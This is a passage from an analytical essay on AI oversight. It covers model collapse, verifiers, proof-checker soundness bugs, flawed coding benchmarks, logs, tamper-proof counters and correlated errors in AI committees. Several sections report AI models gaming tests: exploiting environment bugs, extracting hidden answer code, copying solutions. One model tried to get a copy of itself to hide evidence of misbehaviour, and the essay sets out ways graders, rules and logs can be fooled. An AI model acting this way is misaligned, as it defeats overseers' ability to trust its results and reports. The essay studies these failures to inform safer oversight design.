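Developers could also keep all earlier data. Model k then trains on the original 100 measurements and on every batch of generated heights since. The newest batch is only 1/k of the data, so its sampling error counts for only 1/k, and the error variance is

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²).

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved the same result for linear regression. Earlier work had found that the regression error grows in proportion to k if new data replace the old. The table below shows the typical error in the height example.

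| Generation | Generated data only | 10% new real data | All earlier data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 2 | 1.4 cm | 1.3 cm | 1.1 cm |
| 10 | 3.2 cm | 2.2 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 100 | 10.0 cm | 2.3 cm | 1.3 cm |
| 1,000 | 31.6 cm | 2.3 cm | 1.3 cm |

Keeping the data from every generation works well even though only 1% of it is real by generation 100. The original measurements have to stay in the training set, because a larger quantity of data is not enough by itself. If generation k trains on k batches that all come from the previous model, the error variance still grows without limit, though only logarithmically, and reaches about 5.2σ²/n after 100 generations.

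The loop with 10% real data wastes most of that data. It gets 10 new measurements per generation, but in the long run its estimate is no more accurate than the average of 19 real measurements. Adding more generated heights could raise that number to almost 20, but no higher. If the developers had saved the real measurements, they would have more than 1,000 after 100 generations.

### Model collapse

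Model collapse is the decline of models that train on their predecessors' outputs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

The height example understates the problem because it keeps the spread of the heights fixed. If each model also estimates the spread from its own sample, the spread eventually shrinks to zero, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Random rises and falls in the estimated variance cancel out on average, but they compound, so a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically halves about every 69 generations.

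Rare outputs disappear first. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 0.1% of a model's outputs, and the next model learns the exact frequencies in a sample of 1,000 outputs. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no such answer, in which case neither the next model nor any later one can produce it.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on real articles scored 34. Training on generated text alone raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also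 saw a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly, although these models also went through their data twice as many times.

Image models decline too. For *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues trained a series of models on pictures of faces. When they used only generated pictures, clear flaws appeared within five generations. Keeping the original photographs only slowed the decline. In simulations and in a model of handwritten digits, adding new real data in each generation stopped the decline, and quality settled at a level that did not depend on the first model's quality. The height example behaves the same way. Alemohammad and colleagues also found that selecting the most realistic outputs for training can preserve quality but makes variety disappear faster.

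Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The models got worse with each generation if new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved if all the stories were kept. For pictures of faces, keeping everything only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses vanished. The face result partly agrees with Alemohammad and colleagues, whose face models also had a growing pool of earlier generated pictures. The bound for linear regression therefore does not hold for every kind of model.

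GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original stories in the language experiment, so outside data does not have to come from people, only from outside the loop.

### How much outside data is enough?

Published answers to this question seem to conflict. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is inevitable if generated data fully replace real data, and argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability requires a large enough share of real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed, and suggests that each generation may need new real data.

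Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the loop's error stays bounded. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) uses the term whenever a model does worse than the one that generated its data. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes limiting the damage, where quality levels off below that of the first model, from preventing it, where later models are at least as good as the first.

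In the height example, 1% real data keeps the error variance below about 50σ²/n. Because the error is bounded, the loop avoids collapse by one definition. But the typical error is 7 cm, seven times that of the first model. With one new measurement per generation, the long-run estimate is about as accurate as an average of two real measurements.

Therefore, no single percentage of real data is enough for every loop. The example also suggests that the number of new real data points matters more than their share. If oversight works similarly, a developer who collects a fixed number of human verdicts per round will soon gain little by adding more machine-made ones. This inference comes from a very simple model, and nobody has tested it for oversight.

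### Filtering generated data

Outside information can also enter through a verifier, a person or program that accepts or rejects generated data before the next model trains on it. *Beyond Model Collapse* tested this on arithmetic. A model trained on 10 million unfiltered generated examples, 50 times as many as its teacher had learned from, did worse than the teacher. When a perfect verifier selected the examples, accuracy nearly doubled.

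Most verifiers are imperfect. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that filtering can help at first because it removes random error. In the long run, the model converges to what the verifier treats as correct, provided the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Without a verifier, nothing moves the model toward a particular answer, so its errors persist or accumulate.

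In the height example, suppose the true average is 170 cm, but the verifier's estimate is 172 cm and it rejects every generated height more than 15 cm from that value. If 100 heights pass the filter in each generation, the model's estimate moves almost half the remaining distance towards 172 cm each time, then stays within about a centimetre of it. This is much better than drifting 10 cm in 100 generations, but the first model, with a typical error of 1 cm, was more accurate than the loop will be from then on.

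Yi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a model that generates handwritten digits. It started with only 500 real images, and a verifier selected the most realistic 10% of its outputs for each new round of training. After 40 rounds with a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the model scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A model trained directly on all 60,000 scored 17.6. The digits degraded badly without filtering, and with weaker verifiers they stopped improving early or began to get worse. The gains depended on outside information from the strong verifier, which had learned from 120 times as many real images as the first generator.

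### Agents that learn from each other

Such loops can also involve groups of AI agents that set each other tasks and learn from the results. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a group cannot keep learning in isolation and remain safe. It describes safety as a target distribution, which gives the probability that each possible output should have by human standards. By the data-processing inequality, an isolated group's information about this target cannot increase.

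But it could stay the same, so the inequality alone does not prove that safety declines. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that a safe behaviour becomes less likely, on average, after a round of training that contains nothing similar to it. The argument also requires that some safe behaviours, such as refusing an unusual kind of dangerous request, have already become rare. Many training sets would then contain no examples of these behaviours, which would become rarer still. The assumption is plausible, but the experiments do not test it separately, and the paper's claim that safe isolated learning is "impossible" is stronger than its theorem.

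Wang and colleagues tested two systems built on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and ran each for 20 rounds. In one system, an agent wrote questions, another answered them, and both learned by reinforcement. In the other, agents talked to each other and stored summaries in a memory. The researchers then attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, using an automated method to get past their refusals.

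| Measure | Reinforcement learning | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | Rose steadily | Rose more slowly |
| Harmfulness of answers, from 1 to 5 | Rose from 3.6 to 4.1 | Rose less |
| Accuracy on questions with common misconceptions | Fell | Fell faster |

The results fit the theory, but they do not show that isolation caused the decline. That would require a comparison with the same systems receiving outside corrections. Wang and colleagues suggest corrections such as having humans review samples, regularly returning to an earlier safe version and adding real-world data, but they did not test them. Earlier work they cite found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even when nobody intends it to.

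They also describe conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism and praised a post calling for machines to break free. These are selected examples. They show that agents may go along with each other's claims, but they don't show that any model changed through training.

### Games, code and proofs

Self-play gets outside information from the rules of the game. DeepMind's AlphaZero became extremely strong at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. The rules decided who won, and training could not change them.

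Programs and formal proofs offer similar checks. A model can write a program and run it against tests, or write a proof in a formal language and have a proof checker examine each step. Even if the model generates every attempt, the verdict comes from the tests or the proof checker. Yi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with such verifiable rewards is limited to tasks where success is clear, and that many kinds of training have no reliable reward of this kind. A request for tactful advice, for example, has no clear condition for success like checkmate in chess.

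A checker supplies information only about what it checks. Tests can show that a program sorts a list correctly, but not that its user wanted the list sorted. The reliability of such checkers is a separate question.

### How close is the likeness to noisy circuits?

The analogy between a noisy reversible circuit and an isolated training loop is exact in one respect, because neither can increase its information about something outside it. The data-processing inequality applies to both, whatever the gates or the models do.

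A noisy reversible circuit loses at least a fixed share of its information at every step, but a training loop need not lose any, because developers can copy a model unchanged or keep the original data on disk. In the height example, after 100 generations, a loop that keeps everything still has an estimate as good as one from 61 real measurements, while a loop that discards old data has one only as good as a single measurement. Saved files do not decay as idle qubits do under depolarising noise, but this assumes reliable storage, so the storage is a trusted component.

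The comparison is weakest where models can improve by computation. The rules of chess in principle determine the best moves in every position, so someone who knows the rules already has all the information about those moves in Shannon's sense, but would need an enormous amount of computation to work them out. Self-play does some of this computation and stores the results in the model. Amplification and distillation can do the same. If a model needs an hour of reasoning to find a flaw in a program, its successor can learn to find such flaws immediately, even though no new information about the world has entered the loop.

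Reasoning about the measured heights of 100 people cannot reveal the height of the next person. Similarly, what people want from an AI system does not all follow from what they have already said. An isolated training loop could therefore get much better at finding flaws in programs without learning anything more about which programs people would want.

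## What could serve as the perfectly reliable control in oversight?

Quantum error correction usually relies on a classical computer that carries out the correction plan without mistakes. An oversight scheme also has parts that follow a procedure without judging content. One program passes questions to assistants, another counts their votes, and a log records what happened. Graders run tests, proof checkers verify formal proofs, and written rules set out what people and models should do. None of these parts gets tired, and most give the same result every time, so they seem better suited than human judges to be the trusted part.

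| Part | Can it be wrong? | Can the supervised system influence it? | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing program | Yes, through ordinary bugs | Yes, if it acts on text the system writes | Whether these are the right questions |
| Vote counter | Rarely, since counting is simple | Yes, through the format of answers | Whether the majority is right |
| Log | Yes, if entries are missing | Yes, because the system writes part of the content | Anything that leaves no trace in the log |
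| Test-based grader | Often | Yes, by finding or guessing the tests | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Proof checker | Rarely | Yes, with a proof that exploits a bug | Whether the formal claim means what people intended |
| Written rule | Its text stays the same, but readers interpret it differently | Yes, if the system does the interpreting | Cases its authors did not foresee |

Developers can keep the routing program and the vote counter very simple, so the main risk comes from the text that passes through them. A counter that searches each answer for the word "safe" would count "not safe" as a vote for safety. A fixed answer format avoids this, as MAKER's exact matching did for the Towers of Hanoi.

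Even a perfectly reliable vote counter cannot improve the voters' judgement. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers a checker that accepts any given answer with a probability of either at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. The majority verdict of N independent runs on the same answer differs from the checker's more likely verdict with a probability of at most e^(−N/18), which is below 0.4% for 101 runs. The vote makes the checker more consistent, but it cannot correct errors that the runs share because it does not change which answers the checker tends to accept.

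### Proof checkers

Proof checkers come closest to being a perfectly reliable control. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a program called the kernel checks every step of a formal proof. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users don't need to trust the rest of the software, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof a faulty tool produces. Persuasive writing, which can mislead human judges, has no effect on the result.

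Lean's kernel has about 5,000 lines of code, according to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), compared with millions for Lean's proof-writing tools and mathematical library. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the kernel in less than two working days.

But a small program can still contain mistakes. A soundness bug is a mistake that lets the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. As *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) points out, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a single soundness bug can be enough to prove anything.

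In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. It was invalid because it exploited a soundness bug in Lean's kernel. The developers released a fix one hour after receiving a bug report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Three days before Kumar's publication, Lean (2026) had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit that bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and it did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The bug behind the false Collatz proof was more serious because it also affected comparator.

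Checking each proof with a second, independently written kernel can catch proofs that exploit a bug in only one of the two. One such kernel, nanoda, did not have the Collatz bug. But according to Lean's release notes, Kumar showed how one proof could exploit the bug in Lean and a different bug in nanoda at the same time. If two kernels each accepted one invalid proof in a million, at random and independently, both would accept the same invalid proof only about once in a trillion, but an attacker who knows a bug in each kernel can make both fail together every time.

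Another bug, a subtle one, involved the kernel's record of which expressions it had found equal. If it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it also treated a and c as equal. But its test sometimes misses true equalities, so a direct comparison of a and c could fail. Whether the kernel accepted them as equal therefore depended on the order of earlier comparisons, and a carefully built input could use this to prove a contradiction. According to Lean, an OpenAI researcher who used the company's internal models reported the bug. AI systems can thus help remove bugs from a kernel, but a supervised system could also find one and exploit it.

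*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists three ways to justify trust in a kernel: rechecking proofs with an independent program, proving the kernel correct in another theory, or keeping it small enough for people to check. Each requires something else to be reliable, whether the second program, the other theory or the people.

A correct kernel's results also depend on the mathematical theory behind it. Suppose the kernel accepts a proof that no input can make a program delete a user's files. For a claim of this form to be true, the theory only has to be consistent. If the claim were false, some input would make the program delete a file, and the theory could prove this by following the program step by step. The theory would then contradict itself, because it also proves the claim.

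Finally, the software around the kernel has to report the kernel's result correctly. Before version 4.20.0, a bug let one Lean command report success for a theorem that had not passed the normal kernel check. Another command, `native_decide`, accepts the result of running a compiled program as part of a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that this requires trusting the entire compiler as well as the kernel, and that known compiler bugs have produced proofs of contradictions.

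### A correct proof of the wrong claim

A proof checker tests whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to decide whether the statement is the right one. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a program sorts lists and states the theorem as "the output is always in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this theorem, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The theorem should also have required the output to contain the same elements as the input.

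*AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project to formalise statistical learning theory in Lean, and calls a successful proof of a wrongly stated goal the most dangerous failure the project encountered. Three false goals survived several rounds of review by the AI agent writing the proofs. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing larger and larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The gaps at least gave a warning that something was wrong, but a goal that is true and means something other than its author intended can be proved without any such warning.

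The supervised system may also write the formal statement. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open mathematics problems. People used the model that had found the arguments to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised the arguments, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

A formal proof can also differ from the written argument that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for a Lean version, the model corrected the mistake and produced a valid proof. The valid Lean proof therefore did not show that the original argument was right.

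Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI had announced in September. One step in the paper states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs five, and it reaches its bound by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean check supports the final theorem, but not each step of the paper.

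### What the checker never sees

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

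OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A proof checker catches sign errors if the formal proof follows the written one.

For results without a Lean proof, people still have to read the manuscripts. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had passed a formal check. A proof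 checker gives no assurance about work it hasn't checked, even if that work appears alongside verified results.

### Test-based graders

Most programs have no formal proof of correctness, so developers often run tests instead. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and hidden tests check whether its solution works.

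OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed.

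In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests relied on a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. Three experts had reviewed every task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. Rerunning a flawed test does not help, because it gives the same wrong result each time.

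Some of the tasks and solutions were also in the models' training data. In one task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. A model can therefore pass a test because its training data included what the test requires, rather than because it can solve the problem.

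OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the set's 731 tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

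The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of them must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. Models can also pass by cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

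In oversight, tests that accept bad work are more dangerous than tests that reject good work, especially if the supervised system can try many times. If each wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 independent wrong answers will pass. Lu distinguishes repeated attempts like these from running a checker several times on the same answer.

Cheating can also make a measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In some tasks, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used disallowed methods. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

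| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. A grader that checked only whether the final answer passed would have counted all undetected cheating as success.

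### Written rules

A written rule, like the transition rule of a cellular automaton, can stay the same throughout an oversight process. But a transition rule gives exactly one next state for every input, while a written rule has to be interpreted by the model. For example, if a rule forbids a model to change the tests, the model might leave the test files alone but change a setting so that some tests no longer run. Some readers would see this as a violation, and others would not.

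The rule is therefore only as reliable as the model's interpretation of it, which can fail for the same reasons as the rest of the model's work. A second model could check whether the first obeyed, but it can make mistakes too. METR believes the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so developers would have to test how a given model responds to a given rule.

Clearer writing helps, but it cannot remove all ambiguity. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether any computer program will stop. This is a worst-case result, and most sentences are much easier to interpret, but most rules for AI systems are less precise than mathematical prose.

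A rule can act as the reliable control if a program enforces it. Lu tested this with a simple search program that repaired small logic circuits by changing their operations. When the rules allowed changes to all seven operations in a circuit, the search program could produce 2,187 different functions. Feedback on failed attempts cut the average number of checks needed to find the right function from 1,094 to about 10. When the rules allowed changes to four operations, the search program could produce only 81 functions, however well it searched.

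This works because a program can easily detect which operation has changed. It can also stop a model from editing a particular file, but it cannot as easily check whether the model's explanation of an edit is honest.

### Logs and tamper-proof counters

A log that accurately records everything a model writes can still fail to reveal misbehaviour. METR reports that OpenAI's monitoring found GPT-5.6 Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such open misbehaviour. But if later models' logs show less of it, the models may only have become better at avoiding detection.

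Logs can also be incomplete, or different people can receive different versions. Research on distributed computing shows that a small trusted device can prevent this. In that field, several computers, called replicas, run the same service so that it keeps working when some fail. The hardest case is a malicious replica, which can send different messages to different recipients. If messages can take any length of time to arrive, n ordinary replicas, f of which are malicious, can reliably agree on a decision only if n is at least 3f + 1.

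Up to f of the n replicas may be malicious and never answer, so the others must be able to decide after hearing from n − f replicas. Any two groups of this size share at least n − 2f members. If all the shared members were malicious, they could support one decision in the first group and the opposite decision in the second. At least one shared member must therefore be honest, which requires n − 2f to be at least f + 1.

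Suppose there are only three replicas. A and B are honest, M is malicious, and messages between A and B are delayed. A votes to approve a program and B votes to reject it. M tells A that it votes to approve and tells B that it votes to reject, so A has a majority for approval and B has a majority for rejection. With four replicas, each decision needs three votes, so any two decisions share at least two voters. At least one of these is honest and will not vote both ways.

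A tamper-proof counter removes the need for the fourth replica. The counter is a small device in each replica that numbers and signs every outgoing message and never reuses a number. The other replicas process each sender's messages in order and wait if a number is missing. If M's counter signs an approval as message 7, it can't also sign a rejection as message 7. It could sign the rejection as message 8, but B would wait for message 7 before acting on it. M can still lie or stay silent, but it can't give A and B different versions of the same message.

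The two groups then need to share only one member, because even a malicious member cannot support both decisions. This requires n − 2f to be at least 1, so 2f + 1 replicas are enough. With ten malicious replicas, the minimum falls from 31 to 21.

In oversight, such a counter could stop an AI monitor from sending one verdict to the program that carries out an action and a different one to the auditors. It could also reveal missing log entries, but it would not show whether a verdict was correct. The formula also assumes that no more than f replicas are malicious, so the counter cannot help if all the replicas are copies of one flawed model.

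### Restarting from a clean copy

Without repairs, the limit of f malicious replicas applies to the whole life of the service, and an attacker who takes over one replica every few months will eventually exceed it. Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov's proactive recovery scheme, from around 2000, addresses this by regularly restarting every replica. Each restart loads clean software, repairs damaged data using the other replicas, and replaces cryptographic keys that an attacker may have stolen. The limit then has to hold only during a short period that covers the time between restarts.

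This method needs two trusted parts that the replica's normal software cannot change. One is the recovery program, which sits in read-only memory so that an attacker cannot alter it to keep the replica compromised after the restart. The other is a reliable timer that starts the recovery program, so that compromised software cannot postpone the restart forever.

Suppose a service has four replicas and can tolerate one malicious replica. Each has a 1% chance per day of being taken over, independently of the others. Without restarts, an attacker has about a 28% chance of controlling at least two at once within 30 days. If each replica restarts once a day, that chance falls to about 1.8%. The restarts must be staggered so that the service keeps running.

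These figures assume that every attack is new and independent. If a restart leaves the same security hole open, the attacker can use it again immediately. Restarting an AI monitor from a saved copy also leaves any weakness from training in place, as does resetting a copied debater. The supervised system must also be unable to change the saved copy or delay the restart.

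## Could oversight work with no trusted part?

Restarting AI monitors from clean copies still relies on a recovery program and a timer that no attacker can reach. A more ambitious hope is to do without such parts by having many AI systems check one another's work, with none in charge. Most would be right most of the time, so they would outvote and correct the ones that went wrong. Groups of systems would check other groups in the same way and catch errors that a whole group shared. No single system would have to be reliable, just as no single cell has to be in Gács's automaton.

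Gács proved that a system of cells can work with no trusted part. But his proof still assumes a rule that faults cannot change, a strict limit on joint faults and, for most tasks, a prepared start. His design also depends on cells detecting damage by checking their neighbours. AI systems easily meet another of his conditions, the removal of heat, because a computer can delete rejected answers and old conversations, but the rest are harder for them to meet.

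### Faults that change the rule

A cell that fails at one step follows the correct rule again at the next. In an AI system, the counterpart of the rule is the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Training changes the weights, so if it teaches a checker to approve any program with confident comments, the checker and every copy of it will repeat this mistake in every later review.

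Developers can avoid part of this problem by freezing the weights during a deployment and starting each task with an empty context (the text the model works from). If a misleading document confuses a checker, the effect then ends with the task. MAKER works this way, since each move in its puzzle is a separate call to the model. Many faults within a deployment would therefore be transient, as Gács's proof requires.

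The reset has to cover everything the system remembers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that look for better safety training methods. Each attempt begins in a fresh session, but the agent reads a memory file about its earlier attempts and a forum where other agents post their results and code. This helps the agents build on each other's work, but a wrong conclusion in the file or on the forum can survive the reset.

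Freezing the weights does not fix flaws that training has already created, and recursive oversight trains a new model in every round. A designer could instead treat each model as the state of a cell and the training procedure as the fixed rule, so that the population could replace a damaged model by training a new one. This requires that nothing corrupt the training procedure, but Chen and colleagues gave their agents the task of finding new training procedures.

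### Faults that coincide

If ten systems each fail on 1% of tasks, Gács's limit allows all ten to fail together at most once in 10²⁰ tasks. Ten copies of one model are unlikely to come close to this, because a question that misleads one copy will often mislead the others. Models from different developers might fail together less often.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much such models differ. Their score compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance, given their accuracy. It is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if their answers always match. If two models each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, both are wrong on 1% of the questions at a score of 0 and on 5.5% at a score of 0.5.

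Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a different architecture did not clearly make mistakes less similar. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the questions were multiple-choice, so the results do not show how similar current models' mistakes are on long tasks.

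Models also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. When nine models graded written answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers, the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Part of this arose because accurate models deserve better marks and also resemble a good judge. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

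The same problem appeared when weaker models taught stronger ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. The students gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed from the teacher's. Goel and colleagues point out that this is a correlation. To prove that similarity is the cause, researchers would need a way to make models less similar without making them less capable.

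*Odds Law* shows how much similarity weakens a committee. If the errors of every two members have a correlation of γ, the share of correct votes varies at least as much as it would with 1/γ independent voters. For equally accurate models that answer yes or no, γ equals the similarity score in the example above. At a γ of 0.5, even a very large committee is equivalent to no more than two independent voters, and at 0.1, a thousand members are equivalent to about ten.

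Correlation between committee members creates an error floor only if there are situations in which most members are wrong together. If every member is right more than half the time in every situation, a large enough committee still reaches the right answer, though it needs more members than it would without correlation.

### A good start and the basin of corrigibility

Voting preserves a bad majority as well as a good one. If nearly all the cells in a grid start out wrong, Toom's rule makes the few right ones wrong too. Similarly, if most AI checkers share a flaw from the beginning, they may reject the work of those that don't.

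Paul Christiano has argued that an AI system's starting state doesn't have to be exactly right. He calls an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and helps people carry it out. Even if such an agent has only a rough idea of what its overseers want, it can tell that they would like this idea to be more accurate. It would therefore help to fix its own flaws and try to make any successor it built more corrigible. In Christiano's view, sufficiently corrigible agents lie in a basin of attraction, a region from which a system moves towards the same end state. Small errors from training would then shrink over time, much as islands shrink under Toom's rule.

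This argument is informal and does not establish how wide the basin is. It also still depends on people, because a corrigible agent has to learn from someone what needs correcting.

In a written exchange in 2018, the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged Christiano's wider plan to build a strong AI system from many weaker ones that imitate people. He asked, in effect, how wide the basin is, meaning how quickly imitations lose a person's good intentions as they become less exact. Yudkowsky thought an imitation would probably be safe if it differed from the person only by being slightly less clever. But if the only test is whether people can tell the imitation from the original, it may differ in any way they cannot detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic, and wanted to set up training so that imperfect imitations would be less competent but would not pursue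 harmful aims.

Yudkowsky also objected that good parts do not always make a good whole. If many well-meaning people each carry out one small step of a computation that none of them understands, their good intentions have no influence on what it does. As a test case, he asked how agents that work for a single day and start out knowing only arithmetic could together invent an advanced method of training neural networks without blindly running some larger program. Christiano replied that his argument did not rest on good parts making a good whole. He thought AI systems become harmful because of particular optimisation pressures, so his plan was to build weak agents without such pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He accepted that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful optimisation, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would show how far people can divide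 up intellectual work.

Gács's automaton lends some support to Yudkowsky's point. Its cells protect a computation that no single cell represents in full, and they protect a harmful computation just as well as a useful one.

Another objection was that amplification has no outside measure of progress. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved by learning from its own searches, but the rules of Go determined who had won. A network that learns only to imitate what it would do if it ran for longer has no such check on whether its play is getting better, so its progress depends on where its own reasoning leads. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he did not see this as a serious problem, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

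They also disagreed about some forms of redundancy, but agreed that it could not slow a system down much. Christiano had once suggested training perhaps a million different predictors so that at least one would be honest. Where their predictions differed, people would compare them with real human behaviour. Yudkowsky objected to the amount of computation, and Christiano agreed that a system a million times slower would be useless. He thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the plan. Von Neumann's circuits, by comparison, replace each wire with thousands. By the time of this exchange, Christiano had become pessimistic about using many predictors and preferred methods that verify or inspect a model directly.

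### Recognising a correct state

A cell in Toom's grid or Gács's automaton can correct most errors by looking only at its neighbours. AI systems can make similar local checks on some tasks, such as chess moves and formal proofs.

Yudkowsky gave an example of a task where this fails. Suppose an AI system writes a program that solves a Rubik's cube. Anyone can run the program and see whether it works. But the program might also use the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals, and tests on cubes would not reveal this. Confirming that a program does what people asked for is much easier than confirming that it does nothing else.

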